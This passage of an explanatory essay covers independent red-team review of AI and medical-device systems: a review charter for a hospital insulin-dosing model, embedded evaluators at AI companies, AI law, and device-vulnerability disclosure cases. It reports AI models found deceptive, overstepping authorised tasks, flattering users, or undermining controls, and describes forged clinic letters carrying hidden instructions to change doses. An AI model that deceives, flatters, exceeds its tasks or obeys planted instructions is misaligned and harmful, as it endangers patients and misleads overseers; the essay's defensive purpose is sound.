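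In the same article, an Abbott spokesman said all the issues in the letter predated the January 2017 takeover, though the late approval came in February. Abbott also said it had fixed the most serious security flaws.

Commissioning a review does not make anyone act on the report, correct a rating or explain why the reviewers are wrong. Nothing in FDA's letter suggests that the 2014 assessors ever saw the ratings that contradicted them, or could have objected if they had. A developer should settle these matters in the review charter before the work starts, while nobody knows which findings will be inconvenient.

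### A charter for the insulin model

The hospital group could fit its charter on one page:

1. Timing. The testers spend half a day with the developers while the design of a new version can still change. They start the full review at least eight weeks before the planned release. The director of patient safety decides which smaller changes need a shorter review.
2. Access. The testers receive the design documents and the isolated copy, visit two wards, and may question any engineer or nurse. The director keeps a list of every request that the group refuses.
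3. Independence. The testers and the outside doctor report to the director, and may write to the board's safety committee without asking anyone. Their fee does not depend on what they find, and the group offers none of them a job for a year.
4. Answers. The head of the project answers every finding in writing, within two working days if the flaw could kill somebody and within ten otherwise. The testers see each answer and may reply. Nobody may rate a risk as acceptable against the testers' view unless the document quotes their finding.
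5. Delay. If the new version fails any of the agreed pass conditions, the group does not release it, even as a pilot. Only the board may lift this hold, in writing, after hearing the testers and the doctor. If the version already on the wards has the same flaw, the director can switch off the part that causes it.
6. Publication. The testers may publish their findings 90 days after they deliver the report, or sooner if the group has repaired the flaws. The group may remove patients' details and anything that would help an attacker, and the testers may tell readers that it did.

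Each clause involves a choice that another developer could reasonably make differently.

### When to review and how much to show

The simplest arrangement is a single review just before release, when testers can examine almost exactly what patients will get. But by then a basic mistake is expensive to correct, and a team with a launch date has a strong incentive to call it minor. Majumdar and colleagues propose involving a red team in seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement, and having it ask at the start whether the problem needs AI.

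The hospital group's decision to let the model read letters from outside clinics created one of the model's most exposed inputs. A tester asking questions early on could have challenged that decision in an afternoon. Seven full reviews would be too many for a group this size, so the charter provides for half a day early on and one full review later.

Apollo Research tests whether models work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two more reasons not to rely on the final version. The first is that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. This matters for a company whose unreleased models write its software, but hardly at all for the insulin model, which does nothing until a nurse asks it for a dose. The second is that many risks depend on the controls around a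 model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use. This applies fully to the hospitals, where safety depends partly on nurses' checks and login records.

Reviews on fixed dates are easy to enforce but can miss a change made the week after. A review after every important change avoids that problem, as long as the person who decides which changes are important doesn't also have a deadline. The charter therefore leaves that decision to the director rather than the developers.

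A developer can give testers anything from almost no access to as much as a senior employee has. Testers with no inside help can imitate an outside attacker realistically, and the developer reveals few secrets. But, like the device researchers, they may spend much of their time working out the design. Testers with full access can find problems they would never have known to ask about. But they may also come to accept the developer's explanations too easily, and someone could steal the design from their laptops.

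The hospital group could get some of both benefits by giving its testers no documents for the first two of their ten days. Before reading how the system works, they would try the forged letters and stolen passwords that a real attacker might use.

Many developers will prefer to grant access one request at a time. This can protect patients' privacy, but readers of the report may never learn what the reviewers asked for and didn't get. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that is about to assess OpenAI's tests of its own models, has a good remedy. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it promises to publish what it requests, what OpenAI declines, and how this affects its conclusions.

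### Whom the reviewers answer to

Reviewers who report to the head of the project get quick answers, and the people who can repair a flaw hear about it first. But the head of the project can leave the worst findings out of what senior managers read. Reporting to the board avoids this, although few board members could judge whether an attack on a language model is serious. Reporting to the director of patient safety is a reasonable compromise if the reviewers can also take findings to the director's superiors.

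Even an advisory board of eminent doctors offers little protection if the company chooses everything they see, as St. Jude's battery problem shows. In November 2014, the company told both its medical advisory board and its management review that the lithium deposits had caused no deaths. It told neither about the death it had finished investigating in August.

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how AI companies should treat outside assessors. The signatories want assessors to have prompt, unfiltered contact with a company's board and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding. They also say a company should not own its assessor, give it significant other business or make its payment depend on the findings.

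These conditions still leave gaps. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examined a longer standard from the same forum and objected that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an assessor who, midway through an assessment, is offered four times his salary by the company he is assessing. A one-year ban on job offers, like the one in the hospital group's charter, addresses the crudest form of this conflict.

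Bak-Coleman's harder case is an assessor who merely hopes the company will invite him back. The hospital group could hire a firm for three annual reviews at once and give up the right to cancel over the firm's findings. The firm might still soften its third report to win another contract, so the group could announce in advance that a different firm will do the fourth. The group would then lose testers who had learned the system, but that seems acceptable once every three years.

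The most thorough solution is for someone other than the AI company to pay its reviewers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place assessors inside the company, while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would handle accreditation and funding. The federation says safety claims currently rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies have selected. Tech Policy Press points out that many assessors are small organisations, so a single AI company can easily become a client they can't afford to lose.

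A hospital group has no such fund to draw on, so it will have to pay its own testers. It can at least separate the decision to hire them from the project's budget.

### Making the developer answer

A developer can respond to findings in a meeting, in a general statement or one by one in writing. A meeting is quickest and works well for small flaws, but six months later people may disagree about what the developer promised. A general statement that the company "takes security seriously" commits it to nothing. Individual written answers take more time, and in a long report the findings may end up being answered by rote. The hospital group could limit the work by letting its project head answer similar minor findings together.

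An answer can legitimately accept the finding, dispute it, or accept the risk and explain why. If the testers report that a forged letter can raise a dose by half a unit, the doctor may judge this harmless, and the group can record that and move on. The charter forbids St. Jude's mistake of recording a different conclusion without mentioning the disagreement.

Suppose the testers find that nurses accept most of the wrong doses in a simulation. The group's risk document might still list "a nurse checks every dose" as the protection against overdoses and rate the risk acceptable. The fourth clause would require the document's author to quote the simulation result on the same page, where a board member could see that the protection had failed.

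Reviewers should also be able to keep their original opinion on record. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report before Anthropic had finished revising it (METR, 2026). METR published its first review and an updated one that took account of the planned revisions, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see what the criticism had changed. If a company shows only the final version, readers can't tell whether the reviewers improved it or the company persuaded them to drop their objections.

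### The power to delay a release

In most reviews the reviewers only advise. This leaves the decision with people who understand what patients would lose from a delay, but it also lets them ignore the advice. If reviewers instead had a veto, their incentives would be lopsided, because people would blame them for an attack they had allowed but hardly ever for the patients who went without a useful product. A paid firm with a veto could also keep finding reasons for more paid days.

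Under the charter, the initial decision is based on pass conditions that the group agreed on before anyone knew the results. The board, which has to answer for both kinds of harm, then makes the final decision. This could fail if the board lifts every hold, so the group should count how often the board lifts a hold and give the figure to the testers.

OpenAI showed that a company can stop its own product when, in September 2026, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a language model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

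This is good evidence that test results can outweigh a launch date, even at a company under heavy commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence for outside authority, because OpenAI's own staff ran the tests and its own leaders made the decision. OpenAI might have reacted differently if an outsider had reported the same results. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited weeks rather than years for a new model.

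Delay can harm people, though, and a developer should try to estimate how much. Suppose a new version of the insulin model would prevent one serious case of low blood sugar in every 10,000 recommendations, compared with the old version. At 2,000 recommendations a day, that is one case every five days, so a two-week hold would allow about three preventable cases. Suppose also that the flaw that prompted the hold would let an attacker injure 60 patients before anyone noticed. The hold would prevent more harm than it caused only if the chance of such an attack before a repair was more than about one in 20.

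Nobody can measure that chance, and for a single hospital group it may be far lower. The objection to blocking releases is therefore serious, and a board that lifted the hold in this example would not necessarily be reckless. If the flaw could kill patients, a much smaller chance of attack would justify the same delay.

The group can often avoid the choice. If the attack depends on forged letters, it could release the new version with letter-reading switched off and have a nurse read the letters, as nurses presumably did before. Patients would get most of the benefit at once. A hold also does less harm when an older version is still working, as it is here, than when patients have nothing else. If the new version corrects a dangerous error in the old one, the board should meet the same day rather than wait for its next scheduled meeting.

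### The right to publish

If a developer keeps all reports secret, its engineers may cooperate more frankly and attackers get no help, but the developer can also ignore the reports without anyone outside noticing. A summary written by the developer is only slightly better, because St. Jude could truthfully have announced that outside experts had assessed its devices. If the reviewers write the public account, other hospitals can learn from it and the developer has a reason to repair the flaws before publication.

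Most of the argument is then over what the developer may remove from the review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that even a broad right to redact can work tolerably. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and in return METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

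METR used its freedom to disagree in public. It accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that outsiders with extensive access to the evidence had reached a different view.

Informal comments from staff are difficult to handle because an engineer may tell a reviewer something important over coffee and the reviewer may misunderstand it. Apollo Research, which also has an agreement with OpenAI, can publish information from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The hospital group's testers could follow the same rule, since they will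 learn a great deal from nurses who would rather not be named in a report.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI now allow

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company and see its unpublished information. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

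As Сизов (2026) describes them in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic's terms are more generous than OpenAI's. OpenAI's terms vary between assessors, and Transluce has published the fullest account of the terms it received. The table compares both companies' terms with the hospital group's charter.

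| Subject | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Testers of the insulin model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff with company laptops, office space and roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk teams | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on further requests | Design documents, an isolated copy, ward visits and interviews |
| What the developer can remove | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design | It can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information | Patients' details and help for attackers |
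| What the reviewers can say about removals | Whether they think each one justified | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected their conclusions | That the group removed something |
| Other limits | Anthropic can't veto publication | OpenAI approves the staff; no public results on models used only inside the company | Publication waits for repair or 90 days |
| Power to stop a release | None announced | None announced | A hold that only the board can lift |

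Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. The complete, unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority will see even the results that the public doesn't. Transluce can also raise disputes with that committee directly.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo considers its right to explain the limits on its work essential to the agreement.

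OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. He added that Goodfire's part looked like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire had refused. Goodfire may well do useful work, but the other three assessors are a better first choice for an independent opinion.

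In September, before Anthropic announced the detailed terms of its arrangement with METR, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges wrote that ties like these would probably disqualify a financial auditor.

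The point about revocable authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank can't dismiss them. Anthropic could end METR's access, although it would have to explain publicly why it was withdrawing access it had promised a few months earlier. METR's published disagreement over the warning threshold suggests that close ties haven't silenced it, but outsiders can't know what it might have written if the ties were weaker.

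### Whether red teaming is security theater

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared public accounts of AI red teaming and found that the purpose was often vague and that teams differed widely in what they tested, how they worked and what happened to the results. They accepted that companies might be using red teams effectively in private, but concluded that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk comes close to security theater, which is visible protection that does little to reduce the danger.

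Majumdar and colleagues similarly consider red teaming merely performative unless the organisation records each problem, ranks it, acts on it, and checks that the correction has not caused a new one. St. Jude's treatment of its 2014 assessment fits this description of performative red teaming well, though the assessors may have done excellent work.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, make a more fundamental objection that better organisation would not remove. They start from ordinary software, where the number of paths through a program grows exponentially with the number of decisions in it. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no decisions has 2^30 paths, more than a billion. Testers can try only a sample, and to predict the rest they have to assume something about how errors are distributed, which they don't know. The same problem affects language models.

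They infer that red teaming can't guarantee safety, and that companies use it partly to make their claims acceptable to the public. The mathematics is right, but the flaws testers find are still real. Halperin's team couldn't have guaranteed the safety of the one defibrillator they examined, but they discovered that a stranger could command it to deliver a shock.

Some of the critics seem to agree that the practice is worth fixing. Anusha Sinha, one of the 2024 authors, later argued for combining AI red teams with the more disciplined methods of cybersecurity. Hoda Heidari, another 2024 author, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is also a partial answer to the critics, since a company that tested only for show would have released the model.

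A developer can avoid a review that is only for show by writing down beforehand which results would change its decision. If no result would lead it to delay the release, remove a feature or change a risk rating, the developer could skip the review and save the $70,000.

### What AI law requires

European law now requires adversarial testing, but only for the most capable general-purpose models. American state AI laws mostly require companies to publish what they do.

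| Law | Who it covers | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems, including AI in many medical devices | Resistance to attack, including poisoned training data and manipulated inputs | December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | General-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale | Model evaluation, including documented adversarial testing | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
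| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most computationally demanding models | A published safety framework, and a report on each new model stating how far outside assessors took part | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar developers | A published safety plan, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the provision most relevant to the insulin model. A company that sold such a model in Europe would have to make it resilient against people trying to change its output, but the article doesn't require a red team or an outside tester. The duty was due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027, but amendments that EU negotiators agreed in 2026 delayed it until August 2028.

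Companies can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. As Tech Policy Press notes, the code requires an independent assessment unless a company's model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or the company looks for a qualified assessor and can't find one. The second exception is understandable while so few assessors exist, but it gives a company little reason to search hard.

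SB 53 does not require companies to hire outside assessors, so a company could report that none took part and still comply. Public embarrassment may be enough pressure on a famous company, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits of AI, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

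Three major proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law. Each would set up evaluations of the most advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would address Gyges's complaint that a company can send its evaluators home by putting government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

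All three proposals and both state laws concern the most advanced models, so none is likely to cover a hospital's dosing software. Section 524B could, but its duties begin when a company applies to FDA, and a hospital group that built a model only for its own wards might never apply. The group's testers would then have only the powers its charter gave them.

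## Acting on what reviewers find: repair, disclosure and recall

A reviewer who finds a dangerous flaw has to decide whom to tell first, and the manufacturer has to decide how quickly to act. Reviewers made different choices in three device cases from 2016 to 2019. MedSec took its findings to an investor, while Jay Radcliffe worked with the manufacturer. The security firm WhiteScope told the manufacturer and then lost patience with it.

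### St. Jude and the short seller

When MedSec began testing several companies' implants, it planned to report any flaws privately. In Dark Reading's *Cardiac Implant Flaw Patched, But Holes Remain*, MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, said the firm changed course because it was confident St. Jude would neither acknowledge nor fix the flaws. Others had told her they were "shown the door" when they tried to report flaws. MedSec instead went to Muddy Waters, which agreed to pay it a licensing fee and a percentage of any profits, according to Lincoln Daily News (2016).

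On 25 August 2016, Muddy Waters published claims that attackers could make St. Jude's implants pace the heart at dangerous rates or drain their batteries. According to Fierce Biotech, Muddy Waters also argued that St. Jude should recall the devices, that repairs would take at least two years, and that the company could lose about half its revenue in the meantime. MedSec gave the technical details to the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security at the same time, so neither agency could prepare advice for patients beforehand.

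Five days later, the University of Michigan team called the evidence inconclusive after reproducing the report's error messages on a healthy defibrillator. St. Jude went further and denied that the flaws existed. On 7 September it sued Muddy Waters, MedSec and three individuals for defamation, asking for their profits and triple damages. Star Tribune's *Twin Cities-based St. Jude Medical sues Muddy Waters over security allegation* (2016) reports two of St. Jude's main arguments, that it had released seven security updates for its home monitor since 2013 and that one supposed malfunction was a protective feature.

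In October the defendants filed a report in which the security firm Bishop Fox found their claims "by and large, accurate". *Hired experts back claims St. Jude heart devices can be hacked* (Finkle, 2016) reports that the firm carried out test attacks from ten feet away and confirmed that an attacker could switch off a defibrillator's treatment or make the device deliver a dangerous shock. Muddy Waters had hired Bishop Fox, so the report was not neutral, but it was much better evidence than a picture of error messages.

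FDA settled part of the argument on 9 January 2017 by confirming vulnerabilities in the home monitor. ICS-CERT's *St. Jude Merlin@home Transmitter Vulnerability (Update A)* (2017), an advisory from the Homeland Security team that handled such reports, credits MedSec with the finding and says St. Jude had validated it. The monitor and the company's server did not verify each other's identity, a flaw the advisory scored 8.9 out of 10 for severity. St. Jude released a fix the same day, but it did not cover every known problem, and Bone said that critical ones remained. The pacemaker flaws that CISA published that August suggest she was right about at least some of them.

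Muddy Waters was less accurate about the business. Abbott completed its $25 billion purchase of St. Jude that January, and the FDA told patients to keep using their devices. Abbott did recall 465,000 pacemakers in August, but only to update their firmware.

The lawsuit continued after FDA had confirmed the flaws. In May 2017, Muddy Waters published a paragraph from Abbott's confidential settlement offer. According to Star Tribune's *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs* (2017), the offer would have barred Muddy Waters from telling FDA or Homeland Security about security flaws in Abbott's devices unless they issued a subpoena, and would have required it to notify Abbott and wait 14 days before answering one. Abbott confirmed that the paragraph was genuine, but said the next sentence disclaimed any wish to interfere with a government inquiry. The case was still open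 in September, according to Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017). Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices* notes that the two sides had settled by April 2018, so no court ruled on the dispute.

MedSec's route produced a repair in under five months. Bone doubted that St. Jude would have made the effort if the FDA alone had been involved, and the company's handling of the outside assessment it commissioned in 2014 makes her suspicion more believable. But MedSec never tested that suspicion. Josh Corman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, pointed out that St. Jude was one of the few device makers with a disclosure programme, and that it could not have ignored its own regulator.

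Patients learned that their implants might be open to attack, but nobody could offer them a repair. MedSec also had a financial reason to make the danger sound as bad as possible. Bone said she had no regrets but did not intend to do it again.

### Animas and coordinated disclosure

In April 2016 Radcliffe told Johnson & Johnson that someone could imitate the remote control of its Animas OneTouch Ping insulin pump and make the pump deliver insulin. The company's technicians repeated his attack from up to 25 feet away. The company then consulted FDA and, on 3 October, wrote to doctors and about 114,000 patients in the United States and Canada. *Johnson & Johnson Warns Patients of an Insulin Pump Cyber Bug* (Toh, 2016) reports that experts believed no manufacturer had sent patients such a warning before.

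The letter called the risk extremely low and said worried patients could reduce it by not using the remote or by setting a maximum dose on the pump. Radcliffe agreed that these steps would keep users safe. Patients therefore got the same advice from the company and from the man who had found the flaw, and they had not spent months worrying before they got it.

*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019) calls the outcome "a win for all involved" and credits a disclosure policy that Johnson & Johnson had recently drafted. According to Radcliffe's slides, the company had no formal programme for receiving reports. Both accounts could be true if the policy was still a draft, in which case a cooperative attitude probably mattered more than the policy.

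But Johnson & Johnson didn't repair the pump. CERT/CC's *Johnson & Johnson Affected* (2016), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that the company had no plans to release new firmware. Patients who switched off the radio had to enter their glucose readings by hand, and those who left it on remained vulnerable. The case is a model for disclosure but not for repair, though leaving the flaw in place may have been reasonable, since the attack was short-range and nobody was known to have tried it.

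### The Medtronic programmer and the argument over urgency

WhiteScope's founder, Billy Rios, sent Medtronic a 22-page report in January 2017. His team had bought a used CareLink 2090, the machine doctors use to program Medtronic's heart devices, and found passwords that could help an attacker get into the network that supplied its software. They tried the attack only on a replica of the network.

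The first public advisory came about 13 months later. *Medical device company criticized for lax response to hacking vulnerability* (Winant, 2018), a news article reposted to a security mailing list, reports that Rios thought the work should have taken weeks and called it the most frustrating disclosure he had experienced with any medical device. Medtronic admitted that it had taken too long, but said its staff had determined early on that the flaws did not affect patient safety. It told hospitals to keep the programmers physically secure and on safe networks.

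Todd Carpenter, an engineer at another security firm, defended caution, arguing that a company responsible for tens of thousands of patients can hurt people with a flawed repair, even a well-intentioned one. That is a good reason to test new software thoroughly, but a weaker reason to take a year to confirm a finding.

In August 2018 Rios and Jonathan Butts demonstrated at a security conference that an attacker could use the programmer to make dangerous changes to a patient's treatment. Medtronic had ruled out danger to patients when it judged the evidence alone, but it then reviewed the flaws again with FDA and the two researchers, who had disagreed with that conclusion. After this review, Medtronic acknowledged in its *Security bulletins* (2018) that an attacker might exploit some of the flaws remotely and that patients could be harmed.

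That October, Medtronic cut the programmers off from its update network and sent staff to install updates by hand. The programmers had been accepting downloaded software without checking that it was genuine, according to the Star Tribune's *Medtronic cuts cyber access to vulnerable devices* (2018). Doctors could still treat patients as usual. Medtronic could perhaps have disconnected the network much earlier, because this required no new software on the implants, although it did need FDA approval. Medtronic restored the connection in January 2020, three years after Rios's report.

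| | St. Jude heart devices | Animas pump | Medtronic programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer learned of the flaws | August 2016, with the public | April 2016 | January 2017 |
| Public learned of them | August 2016 | October 2016 | February 2018 |
| First protective step | Monitor update, January 2017 | Advice to patients, October 2016 | Advice to hospitals, February 2018 |
| Later repair | Pacemakers in August 2017, defibrillators in April 2018 | None planned | Network restored with protections, January 2020 |

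Rios told Winant's source that he would probably take future findings straight to regulators. If other researchers do the same, manufacturers that respond slowly will lose the early warning that coordinated disclosure gives them.

In 2019, CISA also credited Rios and Butts, among others, with finding flaws in Medtronic's older MiniMed insulin pumps. Medtronic recalled those pumps that June because it could not update them adequately. The FDA said about 4,000 American patients might be using them. Unlike implants, the pumps could be replaced without surgery. The recall came nearly eight years after Radcliffe and Barnaby Jack first publicly demonstrated attacks on Medtronic pumps.

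### What a late repair cost Abbott's patients

Abbott's pacemaker update took about three minutes in a clinic, during which the pacemaker ran in a backup mode at a fixed 67 beats a minute. In April 2018 the company offered a similar update for 11 families of defibrillators (Mulero, 2018, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*). A defibrillator could not deliver a shock while it was updating.

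Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) gives the results after two years. Doctors had updated about 406,000 devices, and about 25% of Abbott's active devices had the new firmware. Complications of any kind followed 0.032% of updates, or about 130 cases. Abbott's percentages for each type work out at roughly:

- 81 cases of discomfort from the backup pacing
- 28 minor harms, such as dizziness or breathlessness
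- 16 devices that required further surgery
- one major harm, such as fainting

There were no known attacks on patients with these devices, so in the public record the repair has hurt more people than the flaw. This does not prove that the repair was a mistake, because it was meant to prevent future attacks. Abbott built the new firmware into the pacemakers it made from 28 August 2017, and patients who received them got the protection without the update procedure. If St. Jude had included the protection from the start, nobody would have needed a three-minute interruption to their treatment.

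The risk of surgery or major harm from the update was about 17 in 406,000, or one in 24,000. A patient who cares only about serious injury should accept the update if it removes a larger risk of serious injury from an attack over the device's remaining life. For most people the risk of attack may well be smaller than one in 24,000, since an attacker would need skill, a motive and to be close to the patient, though it would be larger for a head of state.

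The average also hides differences between patients. CISA relayed advice from Abbott's medical advisory board that doctors should consider how much a patient depends on the pacemaker, the age of the device and the patient's own wishes. Patients whose hearts can't beat reliably without a pacemaker have more to lose if the update fails, so the board suggested updating their devices where staff could provide temporary pacing. Someone due for a new pacemaker in six months could reasonably wait and get the protection with the new device.

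Waiting had another advantage for some defibrillator patients. About half of the extra operations involved an existing hardware fault that could leave the defibrillator stuck in backup mode after an update. Abbott was about to release programmer software that would detect the fault before an update, and expected this to halve the rate of surgery. But the defibrillator update also included an alert for batteries that drained too early. This accidental fault had already been linked to a death, so some patients had good reason to accept the update even if they thought the risk of attack was negligible.

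Abbott and FDA still recommended the update for every eligible patient in 2019. Doctors can recommend it while respecting a refusal, because a patient who declines mostly accepts the risk for themselves. A hospital that leaves a flaw in a shared dosing model, however, accepts the risk on behalf of everyone on its wards.

### Repairing or withdrawing an AI model

A developer that hosts its own model can usually protect people before it has a proper repair. It can switch off the input an attacker would use, block dangerous outputs with separate software, return to an earlier version or withdraw the model. The first two are often the safest because they leave the model unchanged. Returning to an earlier version works only if the developer has kept one and checked that it doesn't have the same flaw.

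OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, three days after releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard tests and trials with users looked good. OpenAI limited the damage by withdrawing the update quickly, but could have avoided that damage by taking its testers more seriously.

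Withdrawing a model can cause harm. If the hospital group switches off its insulin model, doctors have to work out about 2,000 doses a day themselves. They did this before the model existed, but the hospitals may since have reduced staff, or the doctors may be out of practice. The group should rehearse a one-day shutdown before it needs a real one.

None of these measures reaches copies of a model whose weights are public. The developer may not know who has those copies. It can warn users and ask download sites to remove the old version, but Abbott's experience suggests this may achieve little. Abbott had doctors who could contact patients and staff who could help with updates, yet after two years about three-quarters of its active devices still had the old firmware.

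Disclosure is also harder with public weights. A reviewer can safely publish a flaw in a hosted model once the repair is in place, but old copies of public weights will remain open to attack indefinitely, so a fixed publication date can't guarantee that everyone is protected by then. The reviewer could disclose that the flaw exists and advise users, as in the Animas case, and give the working attack only to people who need it to test a defence.

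### Repairs that cause new faults

A repair can make a model worse at its ordinary work. Suppose the hospital group retrains its model to ignore instructions in letters. The new version resists the forged letter, but it also ignores a clinic's genuine warning that a patient is unusually sensitive to insulin.

The group should therefore repeat the clinical tests as well as the attacks. If it runs the repaired model on only 100 past records and finds no dangerous dose, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 2,000 recommendations a day, that would be up to 60 dangerous doses. The group should repeat the full test on 3,000 records, which ordinary software could run overnight. The old and new versions should process the same records, and a diabetes doctor should review every case where their doses differ by more than two units.

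In July 2024 a poorly checked update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals had to postpone operations. The update was meant to help CrowdStrike's software detect new attacks, not to repair a flaw, but the crash still supports Carpenter's warning. CrowdStrike's own review found that an automatic check had missed the error and that the company had not released the update in stages. The hospital group could avoid the second mistake by trying a repaired model on one ward first.

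For the insulin model, temporary protection should come quickly, and the repair should be given more time. Switching off the letters takes minutes and is easy to reverse, but retraining changes the model in ways nobody can fully predict.

### Reporting flaws in AI systems

A device flaw usually affects one manufacturer's products, but an AI flaw may affect products from several companies. The same hidden instruction can work on models from different companies, and many products may use the same underlying model. If the hospital group built its system on another company's language model, a tester who told only the hospitals would leave that model's other users exposed.

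*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals for general-purpose AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules while looking for them. Companies would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect researchers legally. A shared system would pass each report to all the companies it might concern.

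The shared system is probably the most useful addition, because it does something no company can do alone. ICS-CERT, now part of CISA, played a similar role for devices, checking reports and warning hospitals. The shared system would also be the most dangerous part to run badly, since it would hold working attacks on models still in use. Its operators could limit the danger by first sending companies a description of the flaw, then sending the attack itself only to those that confirm they are affected.

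A standard report form would help with smaller problems. Medtronic spent a year assessing a report about a machine that behaves the same way every time. A language model's answers vary, so a developer who tries the attack once may see no failure and wrongly conclude that the tester made a mistake. A report on the insulin model should give the exact model version, the letter, the patient record and the number of failures in 30 tries.

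### Protecting researchers from lawsuits and bans

Woods and colleagues write that many manufacturers have threatened security researchers with legal action. St. Jude's lawsuit was unusual because the defendants had bet against its shares, but a university team with no financial interest might hesitate to criticise a company that has just sued its critics.

American copyright law created another obstacle. It forbids bypassing the technical locks on software, even on a device you own, unless the Library of Congress grants an exemption. In 2015 the Library granted one for good-faith security research on several kinds of product, including implants that would never be used on patients. It has since renewed and broadened the exemption.

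In October 2024 the Library of Congress refused a separate exemption for research on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Copyright Office, which advises it, agreed that such research was valuable, but concluded that the rule against bypassing digital locks was not what prevented it. Researchers were mainly worried that AI companies would close their accounts for breaking the terms of service, which an exemption from copyright law can't stop.

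This reasoning is sound but incomplete, and in practice it leaves AI researchers with less protection than device researchers. A device researcher can buy a used device programmer and study it for years without the manufacturer's permission, but a researcher studying a hosted model needs an account, which the company can cancel as soon as the research becomes unwelcome.

AI companies could solve much of this through a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who follow published research rules. The promise needs limits, since an attacker caught stealing patients' records could otherwise claim to be a researcher. The rules could require people to use test accounts, stop when they reach private data and promptly report what they find. The hospital group could make the same promise to anyone who attacks its isolated copy of the system, but it should not let anyone experiment on the wards.

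### A response timetable for the insulin model

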